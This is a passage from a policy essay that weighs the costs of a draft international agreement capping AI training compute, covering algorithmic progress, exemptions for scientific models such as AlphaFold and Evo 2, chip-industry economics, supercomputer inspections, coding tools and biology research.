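The study is less reassuring about the draft agreement than this suggests. Its 2023 figure is for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the agreement would let anyone use almost that much without permission. A secret research group could therefore test methods at a scale where the study found large gains. The experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, so the largest gains are extrapolations. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have driven much of the progress since 2023.

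*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two models of how algorithms and training computation combine. Economists and AI researchers usually assume that capability C equals the quality of algorithms A times training computation T, so better algorithms help without limit even if T never changes. In the paper's extreme alternative, C = T × min(A, T), so algorithms help only up to the point where there is enough computation to use them. If T is fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 increases C from 20 to 100, but raising A further to 50 adds nothing. If this model were right, a limit on training runs would eventually stop progress even without restrictions on research.

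However, the paper offers another explanation for the finding. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because companies were building them. If a ban kept models small, researchers might look for methods that work well on small ones. The historical record cannot show how successful they would be, because training runs have grown throughout the period it covers.

There is some evidence that researchers could keep improving AI algorithms with little computing power. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress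 dramatically.

This contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less than it seems to, because Barnett counts innovations, whereas they measure how much each one helps. They find that a few matter far more than the rest. A researcher might invent a method on a small machine but need a large one to find out whether it is important. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then work poorly at scale. Barnett also found that the computation required for innovations that used significant resources doubled every year.

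*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop language models from improving, citing DeepSeek-V3, whose developers worked under hardware constraints. But they used three times the computation that the draft agreement would allow, so their success is weak evidence about research under a ban.

An enforced ban would probably slow algorithmic progress to well below 3x a year, because researchers would lose large experiments, funding and legal protection all at once. A complete stop is unlikely, though, given the evidence that half of recent innovations needed little computation. If AI systems could do the research on small machines, progress might not slow much.

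### Progress over centuries

The best measurements of progress in AI methods cover little more than a decade. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown compared this progress with the historical pace of hardware, but said it was unclear how gains from better methods compound over long periods. Older fields suggest that methods can improve for a long time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a study by Katja Grace of six areas, including chess programs, physics simulation and the factoring of large numbers, in which better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. But hardware was improving too, so these cases do not show how methods progress when hardware stops improving.

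Small differences in the rate compound over a century. At 1.01x a year, the safe limit falls by a factor of 2.7 in a hundred years, a decline regulators could almost ignore. At 1.1x, it falls by a factor of nearly 14,000, from 10^24 FLOP to about 7 × 10^19, which a single H100 running at full speed could perform in under a day. Existing studies don't establish which of these two rates would apply in a world where AI research has been illegal for generations.

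No one knows how little computation a dangerous model could need. If there is a minimum, the rules could stop tightening once they reached it, and it might be high enough that ordinary computers would not need to be restricted. But the human brain runs on about 12 watts, so the minimum could also be very low. Progress in reducing the computation needed might fade as experts retired without training successors, or a single discovery might undo the effect of decades of restrictions.

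Regulators would struggle to tell which of these was happening. Under the draft agreement, they could test models from approved training runs, but those runs could use only whitelisted methods. The tests would not reveal a better method that a secret group was using, so cautious officials might keep lowering the limits even if progress had stopped.

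## Whether scientific AI could be exempted

The main reply to the argument that a ban would hold back other fields is that regulators could prohibit more capable general-purpose models and still allow narrow ones, whatever happened to the limits on training.

### The case for banning only general-purpose AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes the best-known version of this case. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues against building superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The essay's website says developers must not yet build systems that combine high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy. Aguirre would rather have what he calls Tool AI. This would include a model that predicts protein structures better than any biologist, because it does one thing and pursues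 no goals of its own.

Aguirre expects Tool AI to remain an enormous industry under limits on computation. Companies that could no longer make their models bigger would make them better, more varied and more specialised, and he thinks these models could give people almost everything they want from AI. He would enforce the line between Tool AI and banned systems with a hard cap on computation, which is much easier to control than the abilities of software, though he concedes that some powerful and dangerous systems might stay below the cap.

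However, Aguirre proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the Strict Threshold. His optimism about industry and science under a cap is therefore weak evidence of how they would fare under the draft agreement.

The September 2026 essay *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* proposes banning only work that helps AI improve itself, such as automated AI research and hardware design. Specialist models for biology, physics and mathematics would still be allowed. The essay argues that science might speed up for a while, because companies would move money, data and chips from self-improvement to other fields. It adds that without a ban, AI companies racing to improve their models could outbid everyone else for computing power, leaving scientists short of chips.

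The essay also includes a guess that specialisation could compensate for a cap. If a company devoted all of a frontier model's computing and data budget to biology, the result might be 10 to 100 times more capable in biology than a general model of the same size. The essay offers no experiment to support this range, which rests on the view that skills learned in one domain transfer poorly to others. Poor transfer would also make a biology model unlikely to become good at AI research.

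David Manheim, replying to Matthew Barnett's warning about an indefinite pause, similarly argued that a moratorium need not stop all progress. Researchers could keep working, and if experts concluded that AI was safe in particular situations, governments could allow those forms of it. He compared this to banning nuclear tests while permitting the laboratory work that leads to better power plants. *Pause For Thought* describes his proposal as an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would fast-track small AIs and trivial new uses of existing ones, and carefully monitor new frontier models.

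Manheim also wanted permanent restrictions on any system that nobody could rigorously show to be safe, but admitted it was unclear how developers would show this. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and power stations need far less enrichment than bombs do. AI inspectors have no comparable way to measure how general a model will be before someone trains it.

### How the draft agreement's carve-outs would work

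The draft agreement's exemption for research on specific applications does not lift its limits on training, so a large scientific project might also need an exemption from those limits.

The technical body's Director-General would decide which activities are safe enough for one. Scher and colleagues describe two forms of relief:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** The technical body could permit an otherwise prohibited run and supervise it.
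- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** The technical body could presume that runs of a certain kind deserve approval.

The United States and China could each veto an exemption, and they also appoint the Director-General by consensus. A drug company in India or a weather centre in Europe would therefore depend on two governments that might both compete with it. The drafters accept this concentration of power because they think no agreement can work without both countries.

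It is unclear how much the presumption of approval would help. It binds the technical body, but another clause requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for every run above 10^22 FLOP. The draft does not say whether an exemption removes this requirement. If it doesn't, a hospital with an exemption would still need both approvals for each run above that threshold.

A carve-out might not free a project from the whitelist of approved techniques either, because Article IV makes no exception for exempt projects. The technical body could add a method to the list, subject to the same vetoes. The whitelist helps enforcement, because an unfamiliar method in a training run may be evidence of secret research. But a scientist with permission to build a large model could still need separate approval to use a new method.

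The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has no whitelist, and its two-thirds rule would prevent any single country from blocking an exemption. Governments could also appeal to the director or the council if a review takes too long. These small drafting differences could matter more to a laboratory than the size of the limit.

### Which scientific models would need permission

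The table applies the draft's thresholds to six scientific models. ESM3's developer, EvolutionaryScale, published the model's training total. The Evo 2 estimate uses a standard rule of six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. The other four estimates multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time the models' developers reported, and assume the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed.

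| Model | Purpose | Basis of the figure | Training FLOP | A new run of this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein structure | 128 TPU v3 cores, 11 days | 3 × 10^21 | Free |
| AIFS (in operation since 2025) | Weather forecasts | 64 A100 chips, 1 week | 5 × 10^21 | Free |
| GraphCast (2023) | Weather forecasts | 32 TPU v4 chips, 4 weeks | 9 × 10^21 | Free, but only just |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Structures of proteins with other molecules | 256 A100 chips, about 20 days | 6 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
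| ESM3, largest version (2024) | Protein design | Developer's own figure | 1.07 × 10^24 | Prohibited without a carve-out |
| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | DNA analysis and design | 40 billion parameters, 9.3 trillion DNA letters | 2.2 × 10^24 | Prohibited without a carve-out |

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses its AIFS model for daily forecasts. AIFS falls below the Monitored Threshold, which supports the defenders of a ban, but the margin is thin. GraphCast would exceed the threshold if its chips had achieved 47% of their peak speed instead of 40%, and AIFS would exceed it at 83%.

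The draft's definition of a training run narrows the margin further, because it includes large-scale searches for good settings if these update a model's parameters. Developers often train many trial versions before the final one. If inspectors added these together, a weather centre could need approval even if its finished model was well below the limit.

Two biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, already exceed the Strict Threshold. ESM3 is only 7% above it, so its makers could have complied by training slightly less. Evo 2 used more than twice the limit. Both have smaller versions that would face lighter rules. The smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP to train, an amount anyone could use freely. A version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters took about 10^23 FLOP, which would need approval. How much biologists would lose depends on how much better the large versions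 are for their research.

People could keep using all of these models and train them further within the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP, which is about 5% of the computation used to train Evo 2. Scientists could also adapt an existing large language model to chemistry or medicine within the same limit. Sixteen H100s would take about 73 days to reach this limit under the drafters' assumptions, so the allowance is substantial for a university group.

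If better methods forced regulators to lower both thresholds a hundredfold, the rules would restrict more of the models in the table. A training run the size of AlphaFold 3 would be illegal without an exemption. AlphaFold 2, AIFS, GraphCast and the smallest ESM3 would all need approval. Scientific AI projects could routinely need exemptions that only a few biology projects need at the start.

Under Aguirre's cap, by contrast, Evo 2 could be 450 times larger.

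### Where narrow and general models overlap

A model built for a narrow purpose can still rely on general methods. ESM3 is a transformer, the same basic design that chatbots use, and it learned by filling in missing parts of proteins, much as earlier language models learned by filling in missing words. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, a technique that made image generators successful. If research on general AI stopped, biologists would have fewer new methods to borrow.

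Methods developed for scientific models can also be useful in general ones. Evo 2 uses an architecture called StripedHyena 2, designed to process very long sequences with less computation than a transformer needs. DNA, books and computer code all provide such sequences, and the original StripedHyena was a language model. Under the draft agreement, someone who invented a similar architecture for DNA could say that the work was application-specific. A regulator could reply that it would dramatically cut the cost of training general models, which is one of the draft's reasons for restricting research. Both could be right, and the whitelist would keep the method out of runs above 10^22 FLOP until officials decided.

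Some narrow systems depend on general ones more directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs, learned from problems that a version of the company's general-purpose Gemini model had translated into a formal language. This dependence might not matter much at first, since developers could keep using existing language models for such work, but they would lose the gains from better ones.

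The self-improvement ban in *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* has the same problem. Regulators would have to monitor the exact data and practice tasks used in every large training run. A company could include AI research tasks on the grounds that they also teach skills useful in biology, and end up with a model that can improve itself. The essay acknowledges that this ban would be much harder to enforce than a simple limit on computation, but suggests that AI companies might be less tempted to cheat if they could still make a lot of money from scientific models.

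Inspectors under the draft agreement would see the training code and data, so a developer could not easily pass off a language model as a weather model. GraphCast learned from atmospheric records and produces weather forecasts, and a larger version seems unlikely to learn to deceive people or write software. A protein model is nearly as easy to classify, but a model that reads scientific papers and proposes experiments is harder because it needs language, reasoning and knowledge of many fields.

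Narrow models can be dangerous too. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that when they changed a drug-design model, MegaSyn, to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it, it generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. This result gives no reason to fear that MegaSyn would become superintelligent, so an agency that granted exemptions would have to decide whether "safe" meant unlikely to lead to superintelligence or unlikely to hurt anyone. The second test would exclude many more biological models.

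### Scientific work by general-purpose models

Exempting narrow models would not help scientists who rely on general ones. General models could also become better than narrow ones at the work that an exemption would protect.

This may already have happened in competition mathematics. AlphaProof and a companion geometry system solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the silver-medal standard, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six new problems in ordinary language.

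Mathematics is unusual among the sciences. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can often check it, so AI can make progress faster there than in medicine. Specialist systems also do well in mathematics, so a defender of a ban could argue that narrow theorem-provers would eventually find many of the results that better general models would have found. It is uncertain whether they could do so within 10^24 FLOP.

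In biology, it can be hard to tell how much a general model contributes. Suppose biologists share years of their own findings with a chatbot, and it proposes a new explanation of how a bacterium resists drugs. If the chatbot worked this out largely by itself, a ban on better general models would deprive biologists of a new source of discoveries. If it mostly reworked their findings, they would lose only improvements to a fast assistant with broad knowledge, and could keep the current one.

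An exemption would not easily protect scientific uses of general models. The draft is meant to prevent new chatbots that are better at biology because they reason better in general. Science would lose that benefit by design, whereas losing a specialist biology model that failed to get an exemption would be an unintended side effect. The more scientists come to prefer general models, the less an exemption for narrow ones can preserve, even if regulators administer it perfectly.

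### The two mistakes an exemption office can make

An office that grants carve-outs can refuse a safe project or approve a dangerous one. Suppose that a safe project brings a benefit B, a dangerous one does harm D, and the office thinks the project has a probability p of being dangerous. Approval does more good than harm on average if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × D, which means:

p < B ÷ (B + D)

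If the harm would be 10,000 times the benefit, the office should approve only projects with less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. The ratio could be far higher when the harm is human extinction. A sensible policy would then refuse many safe projects, even if the officials applying it cared only about the public interest.

Real officials have further reasons to refuse. Everyone would know who had approved a model that caused a disaster, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a biology model had been approved. If an official counted only a tenth of the benefits, for instance because the rest would never be reported, the highest acceptable risk in this example would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and few developers could prove that a new model was that safe.

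Giving several parties a veto makes it less likely that a dangerous project will be approved, but more likely that a safe one will be refused. If three reviewers judge independently, and each approves 90% of safe projects and 10% of dangerous ones, requiring all three to agree would let through only 0.1% of dangerous projects but only 73% of safe ones. If one application in a thousand is dangerous, the three reviewers would refuse about 270 safe projects per thousand applications, compared with about 100 for a single reviewer, and would cut the chance of approving the dangerous one from 10% to 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the draft has a similar structure, because a Director-General and two governments can each refuse a project. In practice, a government might also refuse a project because it would help a foreign competitor.

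The office could avoid many of these refusals by exempting classes of models instead of judging each project. For example, it could let national weather services train models on atmospheric data with approved methods, and inspect the data and code instead of debating the danger of each model. Deadlines and appeals would help with individual cases. The draft already lets researchers ask its Research Controls division whether their work is restricted, but it sets no deadline for an answer. Class exemptions would be hardest to write for models that combine biological data with scientific text, because officials would have to decide how much general ability a biology model may have.

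## Chips, supercomputers and software under a ban

The draft agreement's chip rules would apply to anyone who designs, makes or owns enough chips, and even a generous exemption office would only decide which models people may train. A chemist who has never trained a model could still end up with a more expensive computer, a slower shared supercomputer or worse software.

### How much of the chip industry depends on AI

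According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips (the chips that do a computer's calculations) and makes AI chips in the same factories as phone, laptop and server processors. They say most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. The nanometre labels name generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

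High-performance computing supplied 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and phones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The 68% overstates AI's share because the category also includes PC processors and games-console chips, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* points out. Futurum Group's *TSMC Q4 FY 2025 Results and FY 2026 Outlook Signal AI-Led Growth* puts AI accelerators, the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic, at a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025.

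Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)* reports that TSMC's target is for AI chip demand to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year until 2029. The company expects its total revenue to grow 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). If accelerator revenue grew at the target rate, it would make up about a fifth of TSMC's total revenue in 2026. That would be roughly a quarter of leading-edge revenue, because processes of seven nanometres or finer bring in 79% of the revenue from wafers, the discs on which TSMC makes chips. The real share is probably higher, because managers now consider the target too low and it leaves out the other processors and networking chips in AI data centres.

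AI accounts for a larger share of the chip industry's growth than of its current sales. TSMC's quarterly revenue rose from $33.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $46.7 billion a year later. High-performance computing accounted for about 95% of the increase, while phone revenue stayed just under $10 billion.

### What lost orders would do to chip prices

In many industries, cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles, because workers and engineers learn from what they make. This pattern is a learning curve. If cost falls by a fraction r with each doubling, the cost after the industry has made Q units in total is:

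C(Q) = C0 × (Q ÷ Q0)^(−b), where b = −log2(1 − r)

C0 is the cost when the industry had made Q0 units. If r is 20%, b is about 0.32.

Suppose factories have made 100 units of advanced chips so far and now make 20 a year, including 5 for AI. Orders for other chips stay at 15 a year, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%. These numbers are illustrative, except AI's one-quarter share of production.

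| AI chip orders over ten years | Total made by the end | Cost per unit (now = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Grow 20% a year | 380 | 65 |
| Stay at 5 a year | 300 | 70 |
| Stop | 250 | 74 |

If a ban kept AI orders level when they would otherwise have grown 20% a year, every chip would cost about 8% more after a decade than without the ban. If AI orders stopped, chips would cost about 14% more. With an AI share of 60% at the start, the increases would be 17% and 38%, respectively.

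The draft agreement's optional production cap would let owners replace old chips, but it could still cut AI chip orders below their present level because few chips are old in a fast-growing industry. If production had been growing 50% a year and each chip lasted four years, replacements in the first year of a ban would equal only about 30% of the previous year's output. Over the first four years, they would average about 60% of that output.

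Lost orders would also leave less money for new factories. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026 and says later spending will follow customer demand. The market analyst Zavier Wong told AFP that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if "the biggest buyers start to pace their spending" (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). Phone makers would then have to pay a larger share of the cost of each new manufacturing process or wait longer for it.

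A ban might at first make phones and laptops cheaper. Memory makers have prioritised the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the resulting shortage has forced electronics companies to raise prices, according to LongPort. In October, TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei said rising component prices were hurting consumer markets, as reported in UDN's *AI晶片需求強勁 魏哲家：上修今年全年營收增幅至44%* (2026). If AI companies bought fewer chips, factories would have spare capacity for other customers.

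Computing also advanced for decades without much demand from AI. Businesses, home users, gamers and phone owners paid for each new generation of chips, and they would still want better ones. The learning-curve example may therefore exaggerate the damage. In a growing industry, output, research spending and time all increase together, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in cost comes from output. If most of it came from research, losing AI orders would matter less, but restricting research would matter more.

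### Why limits on chip research could do more harm

Losing orders slows an industry's movement along its learning curve, while restricting research makes the curve flatter, because engineers cannot use everything they learn. If production in the example above stayed at 20 units a year but each doubling cut cost by 10% instead of 20%, chips would cost 20% more after ten years than with normal learning, and 50% more after fifty. If research continued freely but AI orders stopped, chips would cost 6% more after ten years than if orders had stayed level, and only 9% more after fifty.

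Scher and colleagues expect monitoring chip production to have little effect outside AI, because inspectors can recognise a finished AI chip. Manufacturing methods that would help only AI are much harder to identify, because a better way to print or etch circuits usually improves phone chips too.

Physical limits might have kept some of the restricted research from achieving much anyway. Clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, and each new manufacturing process is harder and more expensive to develop. But as transistors become harder to shrink, engineers rely more on specialised designs and on packaging that places memory close to the processor. AI chips depend heavily on both, so a regulator would have reason to restrict the research that could best compensate for these limits.

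A defender of the ban could also say that engineers and investors would move to other work. Designers of AI accelerators could make better chips for phones, cars or simulations, which would recover some of the loss, and more of it if regulators let them publish and use general improvements. Barnett notes that new chip manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so the effects of a research ban might also be slow to appear.

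### Inspections at scientific supercomputers

Many of the fastest scientific supercomputers now do most of their arithmetic on the same kinds of chip that train AI. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has more than 37,000 AMD accelerators, which supply about 99% of its peak speed on 64-bit numbers. By AMD's specifications, these accelerators amount to about 14,500 H100-equivalents, roughly 900 times the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

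Inspectors would have good reason to watch a supercomputer like Frontier, which could perform 10^24 operations in about two days at 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers. It is large enough to stay where it is, but inspectors could rerun some of its work to check the operators' declarations.

Reruns would take machine time away from science unless inspectors had a computer of their own. They would also give slightly different answers, because chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In a simulation of turbulence or moving molecules, these differences grow until the details no longer match. Inspectors could deal with this by checking short stretches of a calculation, so the main drawbacks would be delay, staff time and some loss of privacy.

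Shutting down the chips would be much worse. Barnett describes this as a last resort for governments that cannot trust their monitoring, and warns that it would eliminate the economic benefits of running existing AI. At a scientific centre, it would also stop physics and chemistry computations. Owners often replace supercomputers after five to seven years, so one year without power would waste 14 to 20% of a machine's useful life.

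### Limits on numerical precision

Chemists often need 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits, because the energy of a reaction is a small difference between two very large energies, and rounding errors can overwhelm it. A rule that disabled low-precision arithmetic but left 64-bit arithmetic alone might therefore seem ideal for scientists.

However, 64-bit units can also train AI, though with more precision than training needs. On an H100, 64-bit training would be about 15 times slower than 16-bit training. Frontier's chips handle 64-bit work much better, so they would slow down only about fourfold and could still reach 10^24 operations in about eight days. Precision limits would therefore be least effective on the machines best suited to science, and inspectors would probably need other restrictions as well.

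Many scientists also use low-precision units to do high-precision work. In the Ozaki scheme, a program splits each high-precision number into small pieces, multiplies the pieces exactly and adds the results. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, so it needs 8 pieces of up to 7 digits each. Multiplying two such numbers takes 8 × 8 = 64 small multiplications, but the program can skip those too small to affect the answer, which leaves 36.

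An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so this method could provide at most 1,980 ÷ 36 = 55 trillion 64-bit operations a second. The chip's 64-bit matrix units perform about 67 trillion, so emulation gains little on an H100. Emulation matters more on newer chips that Nvidia designed mainly for AI. The Blackwell Ultra, released in 2025, has about a fiftieth of the H100's 64-bit speed. If regulators disabled its low-precision units, they would also disable the fast way to do precise calculations on it.

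One of the better replies from defenders of a ban is that it could reverse this shift in chip design. Demand from AI has led designers to neglect the 64-bit arithmetic that many physicists need. With fewer AI customers, chipmakers might prioritize it again, and scientists could eventually have more suitable machines. Regulators would have to allow the new designs, even though faster 64-bit chips are also somewhat better at training AI.

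### Limits on links between chips

The effect of slower links depends on how often the chips in a simulation exchange data. In a typical fluid simulation, each chip handles one block of space and sends the values at the block's edges to its neighbours after every time step. Suppose that:

- A block has 500 × 500 × 500 cells, and each cell needs 1,000 operations per step.
- The chip performs 10 trillion operations a second, so the calculation takes 12.5 milliseconds.
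- The block's six faces contain 1.5 million cells. With five 8-byte values per cell, the chip must send 60 megabytes.

If the chip calculates first and sends the data afterwards, a step takes:

| Speed of the link | Time to send the data | Whole step |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gigabits a second | 2.4 ms | 15 ms |
| 25 gigabits a second | 19 ms | 32 ms |
| 1 gigabit a second | 480 ms | 493 ms |

Each of Frontier's accelerators has a link of about 200 gigabits a second. The draft agreement does not limit link speed, but it treats separate machines as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits a second in total. At 25 gigabits a second, the simulation would take about twice as long, and at 1 gigabit a second it would take 33 times as long.

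Other calculations would slow down more or less than this one. Some methods in quantum chemistry and turbulence research require every chip to exchange data with every other chip, so making the links eight times slower could slow these calculations almost as much. But slower links would hardly affect a chemist who tests thousands of molecules separately, because each test can run on its own chip. The memory limits that Barnett suggests for small, unmonitored clusters would affect different people, such as chemists whose calculations need a lot of memory but few chips.

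Regulators could avoid much of this harm by inspecting computing sites instead of slowing the hardware. A national laboratory has a few large machines, a known staff and detailed records of each job, so it is easier to inspect than a commercial cloud with thousands of customers.

### Software written with frozen models

Programmers could keep using the coding models that existed when a ban began, but coding models would improve much more slowly. The best ones are general-purpose models, so most of this loss is a deliberate part of the ban. Its size depends on the extent to which better models would help people produce software that others use.

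The most detailed evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The researchers compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from exactly one year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have been using AI privately.

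The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that complete tasks on their own. Together, they increased commits, the saved sets of changes to a program, by about 180%. Lines of code rose to about 17 times their previous level, but the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished versions by 30%.

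Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review code, combine it and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In their model, if output at one stage of the work rises by a factor G, output at the next stage rises by:

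[0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Autocomplete increased lines of code by a factor of 3.28. Applying the formula at each of the five later stages predicts about 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. Even with an unlimited supply of code, the model would predict only about 9%. If the model is right, a ban would slow releases only a little by preventing AI from writing code faster, and more by preventing it from taking over review and release. Agents already do some of this later work, and they increased releases more than autocomplete did.

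In the same study, the gain in commits among the first users of Anthropic's Claude Code declined and levelled off during 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. The first users of GitHub's Copilot autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study period in 2022, had no later rise. This suggests that programmers under a ban would keep most of their present gains but get few new ones.

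Even the 30% increase in releases may overstate the benefit to the public. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use during each app's first three months. But they could not measure software that companies use internally, and the developers in their sample adopted the tools by December 2025. Current models are better, so a ban that began now would preserve larger gains than the study measured, but it might also prevent still larger ones.

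Frozen models would slowly become outdated as programming languages and software libraries changed. Companies could retrain them within the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP, or have them read current manuals. They could also improve the programs that search a codebase, run tests and send the results back to a model. The draft's definition of the techniques used to create frontier models excludes methods such as prompting, but its notes would restrict advances in inference algorithms. A company that built a much better coding agent around an old model might therefore need a ruling on whether this was allowed.

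If governments had to restrict inference, coding models would also be among the first models they restricted, because someone who can use a model to write ordinary software can often use it to write AI training software. Barnett suggests that inspectors could look for prohibited work such as AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. The first method would require inspectors to know what programmers were doing, and the second might make the best coding models unavailable.

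### Which restriction would do the most damage

In the first few years, the worst outcome for science would be shutting down supercomputers that inspectors could not verify. This would harm people with no connection to AI, who could not quickly build replacements. Governments could avoid a shutdown if inspectors had workable methods before the rules took effect, and could end one once monitoring improved.

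Over decades, the limits on chip fabrication research would probably do the most damage. Slower progress in manufacturing would make every later generation of computers worse than it could have been, including those in hospitals, cars and laboratories. Exempting scientific projects from the ban would not solve this, because they would still lack the chips that nobody had been allowed to develop. By comparison, a shutdown affects particular machines, and the cost increase from lost AI orders grows little after the first decade.

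Governments could reduce this damage by restricting only chip designs that mainly improve AI training and methods of making chips in secret, but they would then have to monitor a growing number of ordinary computers.

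## Biology and drug research

Many of the benefits people expect from AI are medical, and biologists already use AI widely. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) report that the share of papers mentioning AI terms, across all of science, rose from 5% in 2020 to more than 8% in 2022. They also traced citations of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and found direct or indirect links to 16% of the structural biology papers in their sample. Using a stricter count, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that about 2% of all papers on proteins cited one of the main AlphaFold papers in 2024, though some AlphaFold users probably don't cite them.

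These figures describe the use of existing models, which most versions of a ban would still allow. The damage to biology depends more on how much researchers would have gained from models that nobody has built yet.

### From data to a laboratory test

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding this shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out its shape from the pattern of scattered rays. Since the 1970s, researchers have published about 130,000 unique structures, while databases contain the amino acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

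AlphaFold 2 learned from these experimental structures. A biologist enters a protein's sequence, and the model returns a predicted shape with a confidence score for each part. She might then see a pocket where a drug could fit, change one amino acid in the pocket and measure whether the drug still binds. DeepMind and a European institute have released more than 200 million predictions, so she can often download the prediction without running the model.

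Protein and genome language models, such as ESM3 and Evo 2, learn which sequences are likely to occur in nature. A geneticist can use such a model to compare the probability of a patient's version of a gene with that of the usual version. A much lower probability suggests that the mutation is harmful, which she can check in cells. The models can also generate new sequences. ESM3's developers used it to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% identical to that of the nearest known one. The promising design from the first round of laboratory tests glowed only faintly, so they needed a second round.

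Generative molecule design usually combines two kinds of model. Chemists measure which of a few thousand compounds kill a bacterium, and a predictor learns from the results to estimate whether a compound will kill it, based on the compound's structure. A generator then proposes new compounds for the predictor to score. The generator may be a genetic algorithm, which makes small changes to molecules, keeps those with the best scores and repeats. Or it may be a variational autoencoder, which compresses known molecules into short lists of numbers and converts similar lists back into new molecules. Chemists discard candidates that look toxic or hard to make, then synthesise a few and test them on bacteria and animals.

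### What AlphaFold changed

Two studies of AlphaFold 2 appear to disagree about its effect on structural biologists. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on it submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than a baseline group in the same field, but published only 2.5% more papers. Hill and Stein found that scientists added experimental structures to the public archive as a whole at almost the same rate before and after July 2021, when AlphaFold 2's predictions became available.

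Both findings could be right. The most productive laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold first, or gains in some laboratories may have offset declines in others. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to match researchers with similar careers but say they cannot establish cause and effect. Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science AlphaFold 2* also discloses that Google DeepMind supported their work. Hill and Stein's result is the better guide to how a ban would affect the whole field, because it covers everyone's output.

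Structural biologists used AlphaFold, though their total output hardly changed. Crystallographers can work faster if they start from the known structure of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they used this method for just under half of the crystal structures that had no known relative. Afterwards, the share rose by 21 percentage points because they could start from a predicted structure instead.

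Researchers kept doing experiments partly because AlphaFold's predictions can be wrong or incomplete. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, which estimated that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold places "very confidently" are in meaningfully wrong positions. AlphaFold also usually shows a protein in its default state, but a drug designer may need to know its shape when a particular molecule is attached.

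The clearest effect was on other biologists. Before AlphaFold, only 8% of about 570,000 well-documented proteins had an experimental structure. Hill and Stein reasoned that AlphaFold's predictions added little for these solved proteins but a great deal for the rest, so they compared research on the two groups from 2017 to 2024. They used growth rates because the solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers to begin with. Research on the unsolved proteins rose by an average of 16 to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, and by 35 to 40% in 2024. With a looser definition of a solved protein, the average increase was 7 to 17%.

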